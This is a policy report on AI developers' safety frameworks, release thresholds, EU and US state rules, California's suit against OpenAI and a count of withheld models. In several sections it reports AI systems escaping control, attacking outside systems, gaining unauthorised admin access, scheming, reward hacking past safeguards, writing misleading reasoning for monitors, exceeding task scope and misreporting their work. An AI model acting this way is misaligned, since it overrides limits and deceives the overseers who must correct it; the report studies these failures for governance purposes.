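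xAI had removed thresholds before. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which came out that July, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version, published in August, no longer contained them. The draft was not yet company policy, so xAI did not necessarily break a rule. But a customer who had relied on the draft would have expected some response to Grok 4's results. The August version also had softer wording, including a reference to thresholds that xAI (2025) "may utilize".

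xAI made the latest removal as its own assessment of the danger was rising. In December, it wrote that its models were still worse than human professionals at realistic cyberattacks, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June, it considered frontier models able to give attackers meaningful help with finding weaknesses, developing exploits and planning operations. The new framework adds cyber tests, filters and monitoring, but sets no score that would stop a release.

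| Developer | Test | Mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Simple hacking challenges, ten attempts each | A score of 75% or more in any category delays deployment | Current rule |
| Meta | BioTIER | At least 80% refusals or safe answers, and 40% under attack | Current, illustrative |
| Meta | MASK | At least 40% | Current, illustrative |
| xAI | Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 | Removed by 30 June 2026 |
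| xAI | MASK | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | Removed by 30 June 2026 |

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft makes a firmer promise to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with an OpenAI document, covers weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Staff rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each area. The rating must be low or medium after safeguards, and if Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. Microsoft gives no example of such a pause where it sets out this rule.

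Microsoft's descriptions of each level are qualitative, and its staff may consider how much a model adds to tools already available. Microsoft also checks its safeguards by rating the model's capabilities again once the safeguards are in place. Like the similar method that OpenAI abandoned in 2025, this is reliable only if testers also try hard to get past the model's refusals.

Under its framework, Microsoft screens its own models and any other developer's model that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Customers who use these fine-tuned models may therefore benefit from both companies' standards.

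Amazon uses "critical capability thresholds", and its senior leaders decide whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues report that when a test result exceeds a threshold, the evaluators must inform the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This makes it hard for a bad result to go unnoticed, but the senior vice president is also responsible for the product. The study covers companies' promises, so it does not show whether Amazon has ever stopped a release.

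### Developers with no published framework

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, have published no comparable framework and did not sign the 2024 Seoul commitments. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI signed them but had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had not published one either.

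In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Its reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Those teams may hold models back, and Chinese developers must also follow government rules, but customers have no company standard to check a release against.

These companies can also affect the standards of developers that do have frameworks. If one of them releases a capable model with few safeguards, Google can count that as a reason why its own model would add little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that, through such comparisons, one company's lower standards can lower the others' standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable,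 and a developer could address them by allowing comparisons only up to a fixed limit on total risk and announcing each time a comparison affected a decision.

### How two assessments scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the subject. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

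The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately set an ideal that no AI company was likely to meet. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve considerably by copying each other.

The *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concerned safety frameworks. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades.

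| Developer | Score in the twelve-framework study | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

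Ten companies in the twelve-framework study scored at least 50% for their protocols on go/no-go decisions, and six of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, scored 75%. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with Meta highest at 22%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but does not specify what probability of such harm it would accept.

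A customer can therefore often find out who will review a model and in what order, but not what result would make the reviewers reject it. The companies were also vague about whether they would halt development if safeguards fell short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50% on this point, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute similarly found that thresholds in the newer frameworks were still rarely numerical and that independent oversight was weak. They considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure linked a breach to a deployment decision.

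### The limits of scoring documents

These scores go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still included its promise to pause, version 3.0 of Google's framework, Meta's first framework and xAI's August 2025 text. All four companies have since rewritten the passages that matter most for release decisions.

The scores also depend on judgement. xAI scored 50% for its policy on halting because it said it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, a statement the researchers called heavily hedged. Microsoft, which explicitly promises a pause in its current framework, scored no more than 25% for an earlier version. The study placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers published their reasons for every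 score, so readers can check their judgements.

A framework with a bad standard can also score highly, because the study measured whether a framework contained a threshold, not whether the threshold was strict enough. The study also could not measure whether the company kept its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

The *AI Safety Index* takes more account of companies' conduct, such as safety incidents and the tests they run. It still depends mainly on public information and assumes official reports are true. Its survey could have filled some gaps, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

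No one could have predicted the best-known refusals of 2026 from either assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring frameworks, but Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for a reason outside its policy, and OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra for faults its framework does not track. A company with a weak framework could also withhold a dangerous model on its executives' judgement, and outsiders could not tell this from reading the framework.

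## Laws and agreements that require a release standard

A developer that writes its own framework can also weaken it, as xAI did when it removed its numerical limits. Rules in the European Union and California now require large developers to have a written standard and follow it, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. All these rules let the developer decide how much risk is too much, and none requires it to announce that it has withheld a model.

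| Instrument | Must developers write a bar? | Does it set the bar? | Must developers follow their bar? | Must they announce a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for each large-scale risk | No | Yes, if they signed the code | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risk | No, since lawmakers removed a ban on unsafe release | Yes, from 2027 | No |
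| White House accord | No | No | There is no bar to follow | No |

China's security standard for generative AI services differs from all four because it sets numerical pass rates, so a company cannot meet it by setting itself an easier limit. The official rates still have the weaknesses of any fixed pass mark.

### Acceptable risk under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter,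 and Meta did not sign.

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out what signatories' standards must contain. For each main risk, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, which may also take account of the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

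The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after testing, the tests missing some of its capabilities, and users getting around the safeguards. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two companies could set very different limits for the same danger and both comply.

A company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. This makes it harder to invent criteria after deciding whether to release the model, though the company may already have many of the test results when it finalizes the framework.

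Of the instruments in the table, the code contains the clearest duty to withhold a model. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict its use, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going any further.

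AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so the duty does not cover a model that staff use purely for internal research. The code's reference to "use" therefore protects people less than it seems to.

The code covers updates better than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI checks for gains in capability. Under the code, a material change in a model's tendencies can also require a new assessment if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The company must finish that assessment before it releases the change. Developers must address risks including harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so an update as sycophantic as GPT-4o's might require a new assessment if it could manipulate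 people on a large scale. A coding agent that sometimes misreports its work probably would not require one.

### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets much of the evidence that customers lack. A signatory must give the office its full framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must also give the office access to a model report, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version.

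In the report, the company has to justify its decision to proceed, state its safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official could use the samples to check whether the company's grading was reasonable.

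EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the office. Mistral signed the code, but in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it. Mistral may have a standard that only regulators have seen, or its models may not be advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

The model report is also required only if a company places the model on the market, so a company that withholds a model from everyone does not owe one. OpenAI therefore had no reason under the code to file one for GPT-6.1 Astra.

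### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

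The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

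*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which is directly relevant to the limit that OpenAI promised for GPT-6 Astra but did not publish.

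The answers to these questions could show whether a company followed its own standard, but only if officials can verify them. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check test results and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

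Staffing may limit how much the office can check. When the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter published it, they called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

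### California enforces a company's own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and internal governance.

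New York copied these requirements from California, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. The New York law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the developer includes it there.

How easily the state can enforce this duty depends on how precisely the developer words its commitment. If a developer writes that it will not release a model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking exercises, the state can compare the score with the limit. If it writes that it will keep risks "acceptable", the state has to prove that the company's judgement was unreasonable or that it never made one. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise limits, since these are the easiest to break. xAI published its two numerical conditions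 two days before the law took effect and dropped them within six months. The law did not prevent that change, though it may not have prompted it either.

California also requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report gives customers some evidence about a model they can buy. As in the EU, however, developers do not have to publish a report on a model they withhold.

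Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send California officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could cover a model that employees use but customers cannot buy, so officials may learn more than customers do. California also protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous channel for internal reports. A covered employee who saw executives ignore the company's own threshold would have a legally protected way to report it.

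California's law limits penalties to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $300 million. A single $1 million penalty is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing an important model, though the bad publicity might.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most everyday misbehaviour. It requires a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions if the possible damage were large enough, but it would not cover one that deletes a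 customer's folder and reports success.

### New York removed its ban on unsafe release

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further than California's law. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, does not contain the ban.

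"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", but under the original act a court could have decided what it meant, and a company could not have avoided the ban by writing a weak framework. The amendment let developers decide what the standard required.

Lawmakers also dropped a yearly independent audit and special protections for employees who report safety concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

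The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general enforce a release standard. The state can seek a penalty if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It can also act against materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Customers cannot sue under the act.

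A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule would not prevent a company from lowering its release standard just before a launch, but customers could read the justification and ask whether the company had lowered the standard because of the new model.

The act's definition of deployment covers many limited releases. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Claude Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws in software, so a similar programme in New York would probably require a public report even if the general public never got access.

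Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such an incident might well lead a company to withhold a model, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials do not have to publish their first anonymised summary until January 2028.

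New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A large developer that operates in the state without a current registration can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Registration is thus a condition of release, but it does not depend on the model's safety.

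The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements, a power that California's law does not give its regulator. It could use this power to require developers to disclose decisions to withhold a model or update, for example by publishing the date of each decision and the part of the framework that led to it. Federal action could still override both state laws. In March, the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state rules on AI.

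### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which covers the company's own approach to severe risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law.

The document divides the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers measurable, but the public text defines them in words. Staff compare test results with performance levels that OpenAI chose in advance but does not publish in the framework.

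The tiers for loss of control are more relevant to the problems of GPT-6.1 Astra. At Tier 2, a model roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts in most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. The tiers describe what a model could do if it tried and set no limit on how often it exceeds its instructions, so a model could behave worse than its predecessor without moving up a tier. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

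It has not yet defined tiers for harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring models after release can address this risk better than testing them beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and conversations. But monitoring after release can only justify restricting or rolling back a model, not refusing to launch it.

The EU code requires a framework to describe the safeguards for each tier and to estimate when the company will exceed the highest tier it has reached. OpenAI's public version describes its safeguards only in general terms. It does not match them to tiers or give the required estimates, though the fuller version for the AI Office may do both. Customers can learn from the public version that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but not which safeguards would be enough at Tier 3.

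Having two frameworks may also affect what regulators can enforce. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's only designated framework under California law, and it has no equivalent of the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule on halting development at the Critical level. Breaking that rule therefore might not violate the law.

OpenAI added useful procedures. It will assess the document at least once a year, and if it fails to follow it in a way the EU code covers, it will draw up a plan to correct the failure. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. A customer could use this record to check whether the company changed its tiers shortly before releasing a model.

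### The White House accord and testing before release

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

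- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

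The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets no threshold for release and includes no promise to withhold a model. The closest commitment is to fix problems, but a company could honor it by releasing a model first and fixing it later. The commitment on hacking is stricter, since a developer that knew its model still attacked outside systems could hardly claim to be keeping it. However, the accord does not specify how to test for such attacks or what failure rate is tolerable.

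The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can choose its own evaluator, and the signatories will meet to develop standards. OpenAI has since linked its agreements with four outside assessors to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Neither the accord nor the two state laws require a developer to submit a model for government testing before release. The state laws require large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in testing, but a company could comply by reporting that outsiders did little. New York's discarded audit would not have changed this, because it was a yearly check on compliance, not a test of each new model.

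The federal government can still intervene after a launch, as it did in June with its export control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies accepted in the accord that turning the accord's controls into law may make sense as the technology develops. If Congress enacted the current wording, developers would have to maintain audits and board oversight but would still have no common standard for refusing release.

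### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over safeguards that failed before any release decision. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the protections and monitoring needed to keep the public safe. According to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

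According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

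CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta argues OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. One of the two models involved in the hack was not available to the public, so a standard that applied only at release would not have prevented that model from taking part.

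The suit brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, neither of which depends on the state's new AI law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge misleading safety statements wherever OpenAI made them, not just in its official framework, so a promise that the AI law doesn't cover may still have legal consequences. This approach favours companies that make vague promises, because it is harder to show that they broke them. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because the state argues that the testing itself endangered the public.

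California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the orders could matter much more than the penalties. An order that specified how OpenAI must contain and monitor a model during testing would hold the company to a standard it had not written itself.

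OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Similar failures at other labs could help OpenAI argue that it followed normal industry practice, but they would not show that its safeguards were adequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

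## How often models and updates have been withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic released at least 32 main models between January 2025 and early December 2026. In that period, they are publicly known to have refused to release one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and to have limited another, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. This record is incomplete because no law requires developers to announce a refusal, so it includes only what companies chose to disclose and what users and journalists found out.

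### Known cases since 2019

The table lists cases in which developers held back, restricted or withdrew a model or update at least partly for safety reasons. It is probably incomplete, particularly for smaller companies.

| Date | Developer | Model or update | What happened | Reason given | Written standard cited? | Test result published? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
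| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Staged release over nine months | Fake news, impersonation, automated abuse | No | Findings on misuse, between stages | Company announcement |
| June 2023 | Meta | Voicebox, a speech generator | Withheld | Misuse | No | Yes, for a detector of its output | Company announcement |
| Mar 2024 (announced) | OpenAI | Voice Engine, a speech generator | Limited release | Impersonation | No | No | Company announcement |
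| June 2024 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Delayed by a month | Refusal of certain content, among other things | No, only an undefined "bar" | Yes, after launch | Company announcement |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4o update | Rollback | Sycophancy | No | No | Users' complaints, then company accounts |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Trained further before release | Deception | No | Yes, in summary | System card of the final model |
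| July 2025 | xAI | Grok update | Rollback | Antisemitic posts | No | No | Users' complaints, then a company apology |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Delayed by about three weeks | More safety tests | Not for the delay | Yes, at release | Chief executive's post |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release | Skill at cyberattacks | No | Yes | Company announcement |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Switched off for nearly three weeks | US government order | No | No | Company statement |
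| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Delayed by several weeks | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes, the Preparedness Framework | Yes, at release | OpenAI told Axios first |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | Scope violations and inaccurate reports | No, only an undefined "bar" | No | The Wall Street Journal, then a company statement |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Next Claude model | Start of training delayed by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | No, only an unpublished "higher standard" | No | Chief executive's essay |

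After GPT-2, most developers stopped withholding whole models. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry settled on adding safeguards to models and then releasing them. Developers sometimes still withheld speech generators, because criminals can use a copied voice for fraud without much technical skill.

OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a small group of partners had been testing the model since late 2023, and left open whether it would release it widely. The company listed changes it wanted to see in society, such as banks no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, but did not promise to release the model if those changes happened.

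Three months later, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's advanced voice mode because it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch". It was working on the model's ability to refuse certain content, the user experience and server capacity. OpenAI did not make clear in the announcement whether the safety work alone would have caused a delay.

Anthropic never reached a release decision on an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research advised against deploying that version, even internally, after finding that it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that it had largely fixed the problem before the launch in May 2025. Customers know about the early version only because Anthropic chose to describe it in the system card.

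Anthropic's latest delay came even earlier, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

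Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from Anthropic's public position. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Amodei presented the November decision as voluntary, and the new standard does not appear to be public, so nobody outside the company can check in January whether Anthropic has met it.

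A CNN story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The story names no finished model affected by the pause and gives no end date. The passage StanislavKrym quotes covers only pretraining, and Rojas mentions no wider pause. If CNN is right, this could become the broadest case in the table, but it can't be counted yet.

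### The rate at OpenAI and Anthropic

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of models that could have been refused. The count below includes each general-purpose model that OpenAI or Anthropic first offered to the public or to paying developers between 1 January 2025 and 5 December 2026. Different product lines, such as Opus and Sonnet, count separately. Smaller or specialised versions under the same name count as one entry, as do products built on the same model. *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru, reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they count as one entry.

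| Developer | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 | 14 |

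Anthropic's published list of system cards covers its models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.6, and the company's *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026) dates Sonnet 5.5 to September. The other entries come from individual launches rather than a complete company list, so both totals are minimums. Adding the two models that were never generally released gives at least 34 finished models.

| What counts as holding a model back | Cases | Rate |
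|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | GPT-6.1 Astra | 1 in 34 (3%) |
| Refusal or limited release | The above and Claude Mythos Preview | 2 in 34 (6%) |
| Refusal, limited release or delay | The above, gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra | 4 in 34 (12%) |

If the count has missed ten releases, the lowest rate falls to about 2% and the highest to 9%.

On the widest definition, OpenAI held back 3 of 19 models and Anthropic 1 of 15. Together, the two companies held back 1 of 16 models in 2025 and 3 of 18 in 2026. These numbers are too small to show that OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic, or that developers have become stricter. One more delay at Anthropic would nearly close the gap between the companies.

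The rate excludes three of Anthropic's cases. The early version of Opus 4 led to a model that went on sale, and the next Claude model does not exist yet. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a government order that Anthropic considered disproportionate, so the shutdown is not evidence of how Anthropic applies its own standard.

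The rate also excludes updates. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is the only rollback in the table by either company, but it can't be expressed as a share of all updates. No public total exists, because developers often change a model without renaming it.

### Why the rate is too low and too high

The rate may be an underestimate because refusals can go unreported, and adding just one more would double the count. Rejected training versions are even harder to see. A developer may test many versions of a model before choosing one, and if each rejected version counted, the rate might be many times higher. But most of those rejections would be ordinary engineering, and counting them would give a company a higher rate for producing more bad versions.

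The rate can also be too high, because a company may present an ordinary delay as caution. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait was due to the safeguards. OpenAI cited safety as the reason for the second of two gpt-oss postponements, but it might have needed some of that time anyway.

Some researchers dismissed the withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder. The developer and commentator Simon Willison similarly wrote of Mythos Preview that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to "build buzz", but he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. Maintainers of widely used software had independently noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written reports of security flaws, which was evidence of the danger beyond Anthropic's own tests. Not everyone with a stake in the company sees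 such warnings as good marketing. Axios reported in August that some investors wanted Amodei to tone them down.

Even an accurate withholding rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose two developers each finish 20 models and withhold none, so both have a rate of zero. One tests every version during training and fixes the faults it finds, while the other has a standard that almost any model can pass. Their test results might distinguish the two, but only if the tests are good. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

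### Employees who doubt that some models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

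The sources said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safety measures. They also said that the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning, and that some write a misleading account of it that satisfies the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to use future models only internally or stop training new ones, and several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

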